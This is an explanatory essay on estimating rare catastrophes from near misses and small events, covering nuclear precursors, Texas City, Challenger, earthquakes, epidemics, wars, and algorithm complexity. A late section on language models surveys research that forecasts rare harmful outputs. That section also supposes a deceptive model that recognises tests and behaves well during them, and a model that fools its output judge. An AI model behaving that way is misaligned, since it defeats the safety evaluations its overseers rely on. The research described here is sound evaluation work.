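The *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (NRC, 2025) lists ten precursors for 2024. Analysts received 165 event reports and examined 24 closely, compared with 138 and 19 in the previous year's report (NRC, 2024). Six of the ten precursors involved emergency diesel generators or their ventilation, and the broken generator at Susquehanna counted twice because it affected two reactors. Generator failures led to 16 precursors in the three years to 2024, equalling the highest three-year total in the programme's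 history.

The NRC counted 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. It found no significant overall trend within the decade, and it treats the absence of any increase as a sign that its oversight works, but there are too few precursors to support that conclusion. With about seven a year, the underlying rate would have to roughly double over the decade for the test to have an even chance of detecting the rise. The agency also found a significant decline at boiling-water reactors, but this was the only significant trend among the nine groups it tested, and one such result in nine tests could easily be luck.

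The NRC published its report for 2025 in June 2026. The agency told Congress that no event at a commercial nuclear plant in fiscal year 2025 met the criteria for its list of "abnormal occurrences", which includes significant precursors.

### What the total can estimate

The programme's first reports published an average score per reactor-year, which it is tempting to treat as the frequency of core damage. Sattison gives this average as 2.3 in 1,000 for 1969 to 1979, based on 169 precursors, and 1.6 in 10,000 for 1980 and 1981, based on 58. The reports for 1984 to 1986 gave no average.

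The hypothetical plant shows one problem with the sum. In 10,000 years, the plant loses grid power 500 times and has an expected 0.02 core damage accidents, but adding up the programme's scores for every near miss gives a different total.

| What happened when the grid failed | Expected number | Score of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both generators worked | 480 | 0.00004 | 0.019 |
| One generator failed | 20 | 0.002 | 0.039 |
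| Both failed, power returned in time | 0.18 | 0.1 | 0.018 |

The scores add up to 0.076, nearly four times the true figure. The total is too high because the rule treats each observed failure as certain but gives no credit for observed successes. If analysts scored all 500 grid failures at 0.00004, whatever the generators did, the total would be correct.

Other errors push the total down. In 1990 the programme identified 28 precursors but set aside 53 other events that it considered potentially significant but impractical to analyse. Most of the NRC's plant models still leave out fires and floods that start inside the plant, so analysts have to judge those risks separately. One of the highest scores on the list of significant precursors, 0.4, is for a fire that started inside the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975.

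A few incidents also dominate any total. Two of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, both losses of grid power, account for about 65% of the combined risk. A trend in the total therefore depends mostly on when those two happened to occur.

Changes of definition complicate comparisons over longer periods. The 1986 report counted 34 precursors, but 15 of them scored below 1 in a million and would not have qualified under the threshold the programme introduced for 1987. Sattison concludes that the methods have changed too much to infer overall risk trends from the reports. These changes also weaken the comparison behind the record low of 74.

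The scores are more useful for ranking incidents and for showing which safeguards keep failing. The NRC also uses the programme to improve its risk models, since a serious incident that does not fit anywhere in the event tree shows that the tree is incomplete. A proxy that can reveal errors in its underlying model has an advantage over one that only reflects the model's assumptions.

### Texas City

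On 23 March 2005 workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a distillation tower while restarting a unit. Flammable liquid shot out of a vent stack, and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

BP had instead tracked its injury rate, which counts harm to individual workers from accidents such as falls, cuts and burns, and that rate had been improving. A panel led by former US Secretary of State James Baker examined the company's five American refineries and concluded in *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (2007) that BP had mistaken the improvement for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires, explosions and toxic releases.

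Better evidence was available at the site. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial chemical accidents, found in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) that there had been eight serious releases of flammable material from the same stack in the years before the explosion. The liquid in the tower had also risen too high during most earlier start-ups. BP did not investigate these events as near misses. Three workers died in accidents at the refinery in 2004, and the refinery's safety plan for 2005 included a warning that someone would probably be killed there within 12 to 18 months.

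Managers who relied on injury rates could cite a well-known theory. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), the American insurance official H. W. Heinrich estimated that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Safety managers drew these numbers as a triangle and inferred that reducing the no-injury accidents at the base would proportionally reduce the major injuries at the top. Nobody can check the ratio, because Heinrich's records have not survived. He also applied it only to accidents of the same kind, a condition his readers often ignored.

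The condition is essential. If 330 people trip on the same loose stair, chance largely decides who breaks a hip, and repairing the stair prevents the bruises and the broken hip together. Refinery explosions mostly have other causes. Suppose a refinery has 100 slips, cuts and falls a year, of which one in 5,000 is fatal. It also has two leaks of flammable liquid a year, of which one in 40 causes an explosion that kills ten people. Expected deaths are

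100/5,000 + (2/40) × 10 = 0.02 + 0.5 = 0.52 per year.

Now the managers run a campaign about handrails and gloves that halves the slips, cuts and falls. They also reduce maintenance, which raises leaks from two a year to three. The injury rate falls by about half, while expected deaths rise to 0.01 + 0.75 = 0.76.

Leaks are a better base for an accident triangle for explosions, since every such explosion begins with a leak. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute published a standard for counting releases of hazardous material by severity. The ratio of leaks to deaths can still change, however. Many of those who died at Texas City were in or near temporary office trailers close to the unit. Moving the trailers would have saved lives without preventing any leaks.

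### Weakness or resilience

A near miss suggests both that this kind of failure is more common than people thought and that the safeguard that stopped it is reliable. Whether the estimated risk should rise or fall depends on whether the failure rate or the safeguard's reliability was more uncertain beforehand.

A near miss can raise or lower the estimated risk of a catastrophe. Suppose a plant has had one dangerous disturbance in 20 years, and its last safeguard has failed in one test out of ten. A simple estimate of the risk is 1/20 × 1/10, or 0.005 a year. If a second disturbance occurs the next year and the safeguard holds, the estimate rises to 2/21 × 1/11, or about 0.0087. At another plant the disturbance happens every month, and engineers know its frequency well, but they have tried a new safeguard only twice and it failed once. If it holds the next time, its estimated failure rate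 falls from a half to a third, and the estimated risk falls in proportion, although the plant is still very dangerous.

This arithmetic assumes that the safeguard worked as its designers intended, which was not the case on the space shuttle. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between sections of the booster rockets, and after several flights engineers found that hot gas had burned part of the way into a ring. Because the damage had gone only a third of the way through, NASA officials claimed a safety factor of three. In *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986), the physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, rejected this reasoning. If a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam should not have cracked at all. "Erosion was a clue that something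 was wrong", he wrote. Challenger broke apart in January 1986 after a joint failed, killing all seven people on board.

A file that contains only near misses can't show how they differ from the clean flights. On the eve of the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued that cold would stiffen the rings, but the damaged flights alone showed no clear link with temperature. The investigators later compared every flight and found that all four launches with joints colder than 65°F (18°C) had damaged rings, against three of about twenty warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four cold launches being among the seven damaged ones would have been below 1%.

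Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people interpret near misses in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). In one experiment, students, NASA staff and contractors judged a fictional manager who had skipped checks before launching an unmanned spacecraft. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the outcome varied. The mission succeeded, failed, or developed a fault and survived only because the Sun happened to be in a favourable position. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and lower after the failure.

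In another experiment, participants operated a simulated Mars rover. The forecast gave a 95% chance of a severe dust storm, and driving through one carried a 40% chance of catastrophic wheel failure. Some participants also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. About three-quarters of this group chose to drive, compared with 13% of those without that information.

Part of that gap may be reasonable. If the chance of failure is 40%, a rover survives three storms in a row only 22% of the time, so a participant who distrusted the stated figure had some grounds for lowering it. But a participant who accepted the figure had no reason to take more risk. The responses in the experiment with the manager are also harder to defend, because the fault had clearly occurred and the mission had survived only by luck.

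The way people describe a near miss also affects what they do next. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examines this using scenarios about hurricanes and offshore drilling. People took fewer precautions after a near miss that looked like a disaster avoided, and more after one whose details made clear that disaster had almost happened. An incident report is therefore likely to be more useful if it records how the event could have continued, as a precursor analysis does, and not only the outcome.

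### Who reports, and why

A count of near misses depends on people's willingness to report them. Suppose a hospital makes 100 drug errors a year and its staff report a fifth of them. If it improves its procedures and stops punishing staff who report errors, errors might fall to 80 and the share reported might rise to half. The count would double from 20 to 40 even though patients were safer.

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), a study of eight hospital units, Amy Edmondson found more recorded drug errors in units whose nurses rated their managers and teams more highly. She thought nurses in those units were less afraid to discuss mistakes. The sample is small, but the finding is a reason not to rank hospitals by their error counts.

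Near misses are harder to leave unreported at nuclear plants. The law requires reports, the NRC keeps resident inspectors at every plant, and penalties can be severe, so Sattison calls compliance "virtually absolute". However, the NRC acknowledges that plants do not usually have to file an event report when one of several parallel pumps or generators fails, so its analysts look for such failures in inspection reports instead. In aviation, regulators rely more on protecting the person who reports. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and controllers, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations if the person reports them within ten days.

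Comparing events that people can hide with events they cannot helps to distinguish better reporting from growing danger. A nurse can keep quiet about a wrong dose that did no harm, but plant operators cannot hide a shutdown after a loss of grid power. If reports of minor slips rise while events that cannot be hidden stay level, staff are probably reporting more. If both rise, the danger has probably grown. If reports of minor slips fall while the other events stay level, people may have stopped reporting, and managers should find out why reports fell before concluding that safety has improved.

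## Extrapolating from small events to large ones

Many hazards produce small events, such as minor floods, weak earthquakes and local outbreaks of disease. Unlike near misses, which stop partway to a catastrophe, these events run their full course. If their sizes follow a regular pattern, statisticians can extend the pattern to sizes that nobody has recorded.

### The shape of a tail

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values. Engineers use it, for instance, to decide how high to build a sea wall that must outlast the period covered by their records. Its most useful result here, which mathematicians proved in the 1970s, concerns events above a high threshold. Let X be the size of an event and u the threshold. For a very wide range of quantities, once u is high enough,

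P(X > u + y | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The left side is the chance that an event past the threshold exceeds it by more than y. The right side is the *generalised Pareto distribution*. Its scale, σ, sets how far a typical event goes past the threshold, and its shape, ξ (xi), sets how quickly events become rarer as they get larger.

If ξ is negative, sizes have a ceiling at u + σ/|ξ|. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), and very large events are extremely rare. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy, and extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve. Far out in such a tail, an event ten times larger is rarer by a factor of 10^(1/ξ), which is 100 when ξ is 0.5 and 10 when ξ is 1. If ξ is 1 or more, the distribution has no finite average, so the average of the recorded events tends to keep rising as larger ones arrive.

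Analysts have to estimate the theorem's parameters, ξ and σ, from their data. Suppose a chemical company has had 50 spills of more than one tonne in ten years, and the largest was nine tonnes. One analyst fits ξ = 0.2 and σ = 1.1, and another fits ξ = 0.5 and σ = 0.9.

| Spills larger than | Observed | Expected if ξ = 0.2 | Expected if ξ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 tonnes | 21 | 21.7 | 20.7 |
| 3 tonnes | 11 | 10.6 | 11.2 |
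| 5 tonnes | 4 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| 9 tonnes | 0 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| 90 tonnes | 0 | 0.00003 | 0.02 |

Both fits are acceptable, because even with ξ = 0.5 there is an 18% chance of seeing no spill above nine tonnes. But at five spills a year, the first analyst expects a spill of more than 90 tonnes once every 300,000 years, while the second expects one every 500 years.

With 50 events, the standard error of ξ is about 0.2. Cutting it to 0.05 would take roughly 700 spills, or 140 years of records. The analysts could lower the threshold to get more events, but the theorem holds only for high thresholds, and small spills may have different causes from large ones. They need to know something about how spills happen to choose between the two fits.

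### Earthquakes

Seismologists have that kind of knowledge, along with an enormous number of small events. In the 1940s Beno Gutenberg and Charles Richter found that earthquakes closely follow

log₁₀ N = a − bM,

where N is the yearly number of earthquakes of at least magnitude M, a depends on how active the region is, and b is usually close to 1. Each step up in magnitude is therefore about ten times rarer. The world has roughly 1,500 earthquakes a year of magnitude 5 or more, 150 of magnitude 6 or more, 15 of magnitude 7 or more, and one of magnitude 8 or more.

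The law works over such a wide range because small and large earthquakes are the same kind of event. Stress builds up on a fault until part of it slips, and the slip may stop after a few kilometres or carry on for hundreds.

The line must bend or stop somewhere, though. An earthquake one magnitude higher releases about 32 times as much energy but is only ten times rarer, so each step up the scale adds about three times as much energy per year as the step below. Without a largest possible earthquake, the total would be infinite. (In the terms above, ξ for energy is about 1.5.) It is seldom possible to tell from the records for a single stretch of coast where the line bends or stops.

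Japanese planners underestimated how large an earthquake the offshore fault east of northern Honshu could produce. Before 2011, a government committee divided the fault into segments and estimated the magnitude of the earthquake expected in each, relying mostly on about four centuries of written records. The estimates ranged from about 7 to a little over 8. On 11 March 2011, several segments broke together in the magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake, which released about sixteen times as much energy as a magnitude 8.2 would have. The earthquake and its tsunami killed nearly 20,000 people. The owner of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant had planned for waves of about six metres, but the water reached about fourteen.

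Kagan and Jackson (2013), in *Tohoku Earthquake: A Surprise?*, showed how the planners could have found a better limit. Two plates of the Earth's crust converge off Honshu at a known speed. Over the long run, earthquakes must account for much of that motion, and moderate earthquakes alone do not account for enough of it. By this reasoning, the largest possible earthquake in any such zone has a magnitude between about 9.0 and 9.7, and the Tohoku area should have a magnitude 9 roughly every 350 years. If so, a 400-year record had about a 32% chance of containing none, so the absence of one was weak evidence for a lower limit. Geologists had also found sand that a tsunami carried far inland in 869, which suggested that larger earthquakes were possible.

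### Epidemics and wars

Records of epidemics are much shorter and less reliable. *Intensity and Frequency of Extreme Novel Epidemics* (Marani et al., 2021) covers epidemics between 1600 and 1945 and measures the intensity of each as deaths per year relative to world population. The number of epidemics varied greatly from one period to another, but their intensities followed the same heavy-tailed generalised Pareto distribution throughout. The researchers inferred that extreme epidemics are less rare than people tend to assume.

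Researchers disagree about how heavy the tail of epidemic deaths is. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) examined 72 epidemics over about 2,500 years and found a tail so heavy that the average death toll would be infinite if the world's population did not limit it. *Tail of the Distribution of Fatalities in Epidemics* (Corral, 2021) reanalysed the data and found that distributions without such a heavy tail fit equally well. Corral drew artificial samples from one of them, the lognormal, and could not distinguish them from the real record. The 50 spills presented the same problem, but the epidemic data are worse.

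Extending such a fit to human extinction is even less reliable. When Duke University announced the work by Marani and colleagues, it said that a pandemic capable of killing everyone was statistically likely within 12,000 years. If such pandemics came at that average interval, the chance of our species surviving for 200,000 years would have been less than one in ten million. Early humans lived in scattered bands, which would have slowed the spread of disease, so their survival does not fully refute the estimate. But a disease that kills everyone has to reach isolated islands and kill even the most resistant people, and no epidemic in the record came close to doing that.

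In *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars*, Clauset (2018) analysed 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Above about 7,000 battle deaths, a war ten times deadlier was only about 3.4 times rarer. With a tail that heavy, long quiet periods are common, and he calculated that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years to be statistically significant evidence of change. In *On the Statistical Properties and Tail Risk of Violent Conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2016) reached a similar conclusion from 2,000 years of conflicts. Even after capping a war's possible death toll at the size of the population, they found that the true average death toll is considerably higher than the recorded average.

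Cunen, Hjort and Nygård (2020) disagree. In *Statistical Sightings of Better Angels*, they modelled the whole distribution of battle deaths rather than only the largest wars, and found evidence that wars became less deadly, most likely around 1950. The disagreement is partly about method, since smaller wars provide more data but may be a poor guide to the largest.

Clauset's model also implied a median wait of about 1,300 years for a war with a billion battle deaths, around sixty times the number in the Second World War. This estimate deserves little weight because only one of the 95 wars involved nuclear weapons, and only in its final days, whereas a war with a billion deaths would almost certainly be nuclear. The probability of such a war depends on arsenals, alliances and warning systems, and the size of nineteenth-century wars provides almost no information about these.

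### When large events have other causes

Extrapolation works if the same mechanism produces the small events and the large ones, as it does for earthquakes over most of their range. In refineries, different mechanisms produce minor injuries and explosions, so managers who apply Heinrich's triangle to slips and cuts learn little about the risk of an explosion.

A threshold can make small events a poor guide to large ones even when the underlying process is smooth. Suppose a town has a four-metre levee. The town stays dry if the river rises to 3.9 metres and floods if it rises to 4.1. If the river has never topped the levee, an analyst who extrapolated from past damage would expect none. The analyst should extrapolate the height of the river instead and work out the damage separately. Epidemics have a similar threshold. If each infected person infects 0.9 others on average, an outbreak that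 starts with one case ends after ten cases on average. If a mutation raises the figure to 1.1, some outbreaks will keep growing until they run short of people to infect, even though the record of earlier outbreaks contains only small ones.

Historical records contain no evidence of mechanisms that didn't yet exist, such as nuclear weapons. A segmented fault is a milder case, because the rupture that joined the segments off Honshu was physically ordinary, though the written history included no such rupture.

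People also behave differently when the stakes are high. Governments may take more care in a crisis that could turn nuclear than in a border clash, so extrapolating from small wars could overestimate the danger of the largest. Extrapolating from small attacks would underestimate the danger of large ones if attackers save a weapon until it can do the most harm. No estimate of ξ can show which of these is happening, because that depends on what people would do in a situation they have not yet faced.

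### Forecasting rare outputs of language models

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, composes its replies partly at random, so it may refuse a dangerous request a thousand times and then comply. Developers test models on hundreds or thousands of queries before release, but users send billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses extreme value theory to extrapolate part of the way from the scale of testing to the scale of use.

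The researchers first measured each test query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. These probabilities are informative even when every reply in the test was harmless, because one query may have a one in a thousand chance of producing a harmful reply and another a one in a billion chance. The researchers then took the ten queries with the highest probabilities, converted each probability p to the score −log(−log p), and fitted a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the fraction of queries that scored at least as high. They extended the line to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of queries.

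In effect, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by a constant. Suppose the worst query in a hundred has a 1 in a million chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst in a thousand has a 1 in 10,000 chance. In base 10, −log p has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase, it will be 2.67 for the worst query in 10,000, a chance of about 1 in 460, and 1.78 for the worst in 100,000, a chance of about 1 in 60. The straight line corresponds to ξ = 0 for the scores.

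Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 computer-written queries for each. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful answer rather than of any harmful answer. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of settings, this fell to 72%, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fitted a lognormal curve to all the queries. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler one.

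In a smaller test, the researchers sampled full replies from one model and looked for useful instructions anywhere in the text. The forecasts of whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time were right in 75% of cases.

These results are good enough to warn a developer that a failure is likely to appear after release. However, Jones and colleagues drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, so the results do not cover changes in the kind of query, which happen when real attackers adapt to the model. They also extrapolated by a factor of about a thousand at most, while going from a thousand test queries to a billion real ones would require a factor of a million.

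### Cheaper estimates

Measuring small elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling is slow, but *importance sampling* can speed it up. Researchers sample from an altered version of the model that shows the behaviour far more often, then correct for the alteration. If a particular reply has a one in a million chance under the original model and a one in ten chance under the altered one, each appearance counts as 1/100,000 of a hit.

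Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied this to 313 harmful requests and five models that developers had trained to refuse them. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also showed that a single try can miss many failures. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when the researchers took only its most likely reply, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when they sampled 10,000 replies to each.

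Rewording a request without changing its meaning could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated probability rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. Measuring only the original wording, however precisely, would have missed this higher risk. Angell and colleagues therefore estimated the risk for 7,725 reworded requests and used 30% of them to forecast the worst case among the rest, with good results. Because they split the requests at random, versions of the same request probably appeared in both groups, which makes this test easier than forecasting the risk from new users' requests.

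Later methods reach much rarer outputs. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimated the probabilities of more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on two fairly small models. For the events that were easiest to check, those rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average over 800 times more efficient than plain sampling, even counting the work of preparing the altered model. On the smaller model, the error for events this rare was within about 1.2 orders of magnitude on average in 95% of repeated runs.

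Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use the original model instead of an altered one. They pause it partway through many replies, copy those that seem to be heading towards the rare event, and drop some of the others. The copies share the statistical weight of the originals, so choosing the wrong replies to copy makes the estimate noisier but leaves it correct on average.

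### Estimating a probability without an example

All these methods depend on the model producing the bad output at some point, or at least on measuring a small chance of it on the queries tested. They would not help with a model that, like an attacker who waits, recognised tests and behaved well during them. Its elicitation probabilities would be almost zero on every test query, so there would be no trend to extrapolate.

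The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the probability from the model's internal workings instead. Suppose an action counts as catastrophic only if 20 internal features are all active, and each is active on one input in a hundred. If the features are independent, the probability is (1/100)^20, or 10^−40. Researchers can calculate this without finding a catastrophic input.

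The example has the same weakness as an event tree that multiplies the failure rates of two identical generators. If one input in a million activated all 20 features through a common cause, the true probability would be at least 10^−6 and the calculation would be wrong by 34 orders of magnitude. A model's deliberate decision to do harm would be such a cause. For this reason, the center expects deceptive models to behave catastrophically far more often than harmless ones, so a useful method would have to find the common cause inside the network. A rough estimate might then be enough to tell the two kinds of model apart.

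Wu and Hilton tested early versions of this idea in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They estimated how often random input text would make small language models, with one, two and four layers, choose a particular next token (a word or part of one). They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, and selected tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, too few for plain sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

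Two of their four methods used importance sampling to search for inputs that produced the token. The other two extrapolated from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs. The better of these split each recorded internal state into two uncorrelated parts and combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 real states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the researchers calculated how many would produce the token. Recombining the parts this way is valid only if they are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

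Both importance sampling methods did better than this recombination method, which did better than plain sampling. The fourth method, which fitted a bell curve, barely improved on a constant guess. But searching for inputs must fail in some cases. For example, a cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output. Yet anyone can estimate the probability of that output by treating the scrambled result as random.

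Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied a new method to the same test. The method approaches the rare event through a series of intermediate levels inside the network. It generally did better than the recombination method when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the recombination method did better because it tends to overestimate. Someone assessing a catastrophic risk may prefer to overestimate it, but an estimate that is usually too high is not an upper bound, because it can sometimes be too low.

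The Alignment Research Center has meanwhile turned to simpler networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied untrained networks with random weights. Their method starts with a description of the input distribution and calculates how its averages, correlations and some finer features change at each layer, without running the network on any input. In one test, it used about as much computing as 5,695 ordinary runs. With that many runs, plain sampling does worse than guessing zero once the probability being estimated falls below 1 in 5,695. The new method had an error of less than 30% at probabilities a hundred times lower, and it still beat every alternative they tried until probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower.

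This method improves on sampling, but a random network has not learned anything and has no goals to conceal. Training creates structure that the method ignores. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained models, includes one with 432 adjustable numbers, compared with billions in a large language model. The center would regard just matching the accuracy of sampling on this small model as a major breakthrough. Even for random networks, the method gets worse as layers are added, and the center is now offering at least $100,000 in prizes for improvements, according to its *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*.

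Even with better estimation methods, researchers would still have to define the event. Wu and Hilton could count how often a model chose a particular token, but nobody has a similarly exact test for a catastrophic action. Researchers would have to use another program to judge the model's outputs, and the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* points out that a model smarter than the judge could find ways to fool it. The estimated probability of catastrophe would then be too low because the judge had missed catastrophic actions.

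## Worst-case complexity as a stand-in for practical difficulty

Jones and colleagues could forecast a language model's rare failures because they drew their test queries and their later queries from the same source. In real use, nobody knows which inputs a system will receive, or how often. Computer scientists have long had this problem with the simpler question of how long a program will take to run. An algorithm, the step-by-step procedure a program follows, is quick on some inputs and slow on others, so its average running time depends on how often each input comes up. Someone writing a general sorting routine can't know those frequencies, since strangers will use it on all kinds of lists. Theorists therefore usually prove results about the maximum running time instead of the average.

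### Replacing an average with a maximum

Insertion sort sorts a list by taking one item at a time and comparing it with the items already sorted, starting from the largest, until it finds the right place. The list 1, 2, 3, 4 takes three comparisons and the list 4, 3, 2, 1 takes six. A list of 1,000 items takes between 999 and 499,500 comparisons, averaging about 250,000 if every order is equally likely. A shop that adds a few purchases a day to a sorted list will stay near the low end, while someone whose lists always arrive in reverse order will always be at the high end.

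Let C(x) be the number of steps an algorithm takes on input x. Its *worst-case complexity* for inputs of size n is

max C(x), over all inputs x of size n.

The formula for worst-case complexity contains no probabilities. Since an average can't exceed a maximum, the worst-case running time is an upper bound on the average running time for every possible pattern of use.

Merge sort splits a list in half, sorts each half and merges the two. For 1,000 items it needs between about 5,000 and 9,000 comparisons, whatever order the items start in. Roughgarden (2020), in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, uses these two algorithms to show how worst-case analysis ranks algorithms. Worst-case analysis favours merge sort, which is good advice for an unknown user but bad for the shop with the sorted list.

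Exact counts depend on details of the program, so theorists usually keep only the growth rate. A count is O(n²) if it stays below some constant times n² once the input size n is large enough. Insertion sort is O(n²) and merge sort is O(n log n), and the difference between them becomes very large as inputs grow.

| Size n | n² | n³ | 2^n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 400 | 8,000 | 1,048,576 |
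| 30 | 900 | 27,000 | 1,073,741,824 |
| 70 | 4,900 | 343,000 | about 10^21 |

An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps it takes stays below some fixed power of the input size n, and in *exponential time* if that number grows like 2^n. A computer a thousand times faster lets an n² algorithm handle inputs about 32 times larger in the same time, but lets a 2^n algorithm handle only about ten more items. Theorists therefore treat polynomial time as a rough stand-in for "practical".

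### A fast algorithm with a terrible worst case

The proxy's best-known failure concerns linear programming, the problem of making some total as large as possible within a set of limits. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way To Optimize* (2025) gives the example of a company that makes armoires, beds and chairs. An armoire earns three times as much as a chair and a bed earns twice as much, so profit is proportional to 3a + 2b + c. The company can make at most 50 items a month, including no more than 20 armoires and fewer than 24 chairs.

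On a three-dimensional graph, these limits enclose a solid with flat faces, and at least one of its corners is a best plan. The simplex method, which the mathematician George Dantzig invented in 1947, starts at a corner and moves along the edges to better corners until it can't reach a better one. Here it starts with no furniture, raises a to 20 for a profit of 60, raises b to 30 for a profit of 120, and stops.

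The simplex method seldom takes many more steps on large problems than their size would suggest. According to *CSC 445/545 Notes 1.6*, lecture notes from the University of Victoria, Dantzig reported in 1963 that problems with m constraints, for m below 50, usually took fewer than 1.5m steps and only rarely 3m. Companies now use the method on problems with millions of variables. This record suggested that the method might run in polynomial time on every input.

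In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty showed that the simplex method can take exponentially many steps in the worst case. In a small version of their construction from the lecture notes, the goal is to maximize 10x₁ + x₂ when x₁ is at most 1 and 20x₁ + x₂ is at most 100. Dantzig's original rule raises the variable that adds most per unit, so the method begins with x₁.

| Step | x₁ | x₂ | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
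| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 80 | 90 |
| 3 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Raising x₂ first would have reached the answer in one step. The rule picks x₁ first because it earns ten times as much per unit, but x₁ can rise by only one unit, and the method later has to undo that choice. A problem of the same design takes 7 steps with three variables, 15 with four, and 2^n − 1 with n, because the method visits every corner. In the Princeton lecture *Linear Programming*, Vanderbei (2007) calculates that a problem with 70 variables would take 40 billion years at a thousand steps a second. At the time, people routinely solved problems with 10,000 to 100,000 variables.

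The simplex method solves the Klee–Minty problem in a single step if its rule is to raise the variable that adds *least* per unit, but mathematicians have built similarly hard problems for almost every fixed rule.

Ranking methods by worst-case growth rate also favored a slower one. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that another method, the ellipsoid algorithm, solves every linear program in polynomial time, but in practice it was too slow to compete with the simplex method.

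### Repairing the proxy with randomness

An obvious fix is to average over random inputs. In the late 1970s and 1980s, Karl Heinz Borgwardt and others proved that versions of the simplex method take polynomial time on average for several kinds of random linear program. But few linear programs that people want to solve look random. Each constraint typically involves only a few of the variables, so fewer than 0.1% of the coefficients are nonzero, whereas practically all of them are nonzero in Borgwardt's programs.

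The mathematician Alan Edelman warned that it is a mistake to "psychologically link" a random matrix with a typical one. Large random matrices have very predictable properties that real data may not share. Roughgarden adds that algorithms optimised for one assumed distribution tend to break when the inputs change.

Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, combined the two approaches. An adversary chooses any input at all, and then chance alters it slightly. The *smoothed complexity* is

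max E[C(x + noise)], over all inputs x of size n,

where E is the average over the noise. Its standard deviation is a fraction σ of the size of x. As σ approaches zero, the formula becomes the worst case. When σ is so large that the noise swamps the adversary's choice, it becomes an average over random inputs.

Suppose two algorithms each take a number between 0 and 1 and usually need 10 steps. Algorithm A needs a million steps if the input is within a ten-millionth of 0.5. Algorithm B needs a million steps for any input from 0.50 to 0.51. Random noise shifts each input by up to 0.001 in either direction, with every shift equally likely.

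| Measure | Steps for A | Steps for B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Average over all inputs | 10.2 | 10,010 |
| Smoothed | 110 | 1,000,000 |

A and B have the same worst case, although A's slow inputs are almost impossible to hit by accident. B's slow inputs cluster near 0.505, so its average running time is little use to someone whose inputs all fall there. Smoothed analysis distinguishes isolated slow inputs from clustered ones. In the Heidelberg Laureate Forum interview *What is smoothed analysis?*, Spielman credited Teng with the image of someone trying to build a slow example while wearing boxing gloves.

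Spielman and Teng proved that a version of the simplex method has polynomial smoothed complexity. If real data contain some measurement error, this would explain why nobody runs into the Klee–Minty problem by chance. The original bound was extremely loose, however. For d variables and n limits it grows as

σ^(−30) × d^55 × n^86.

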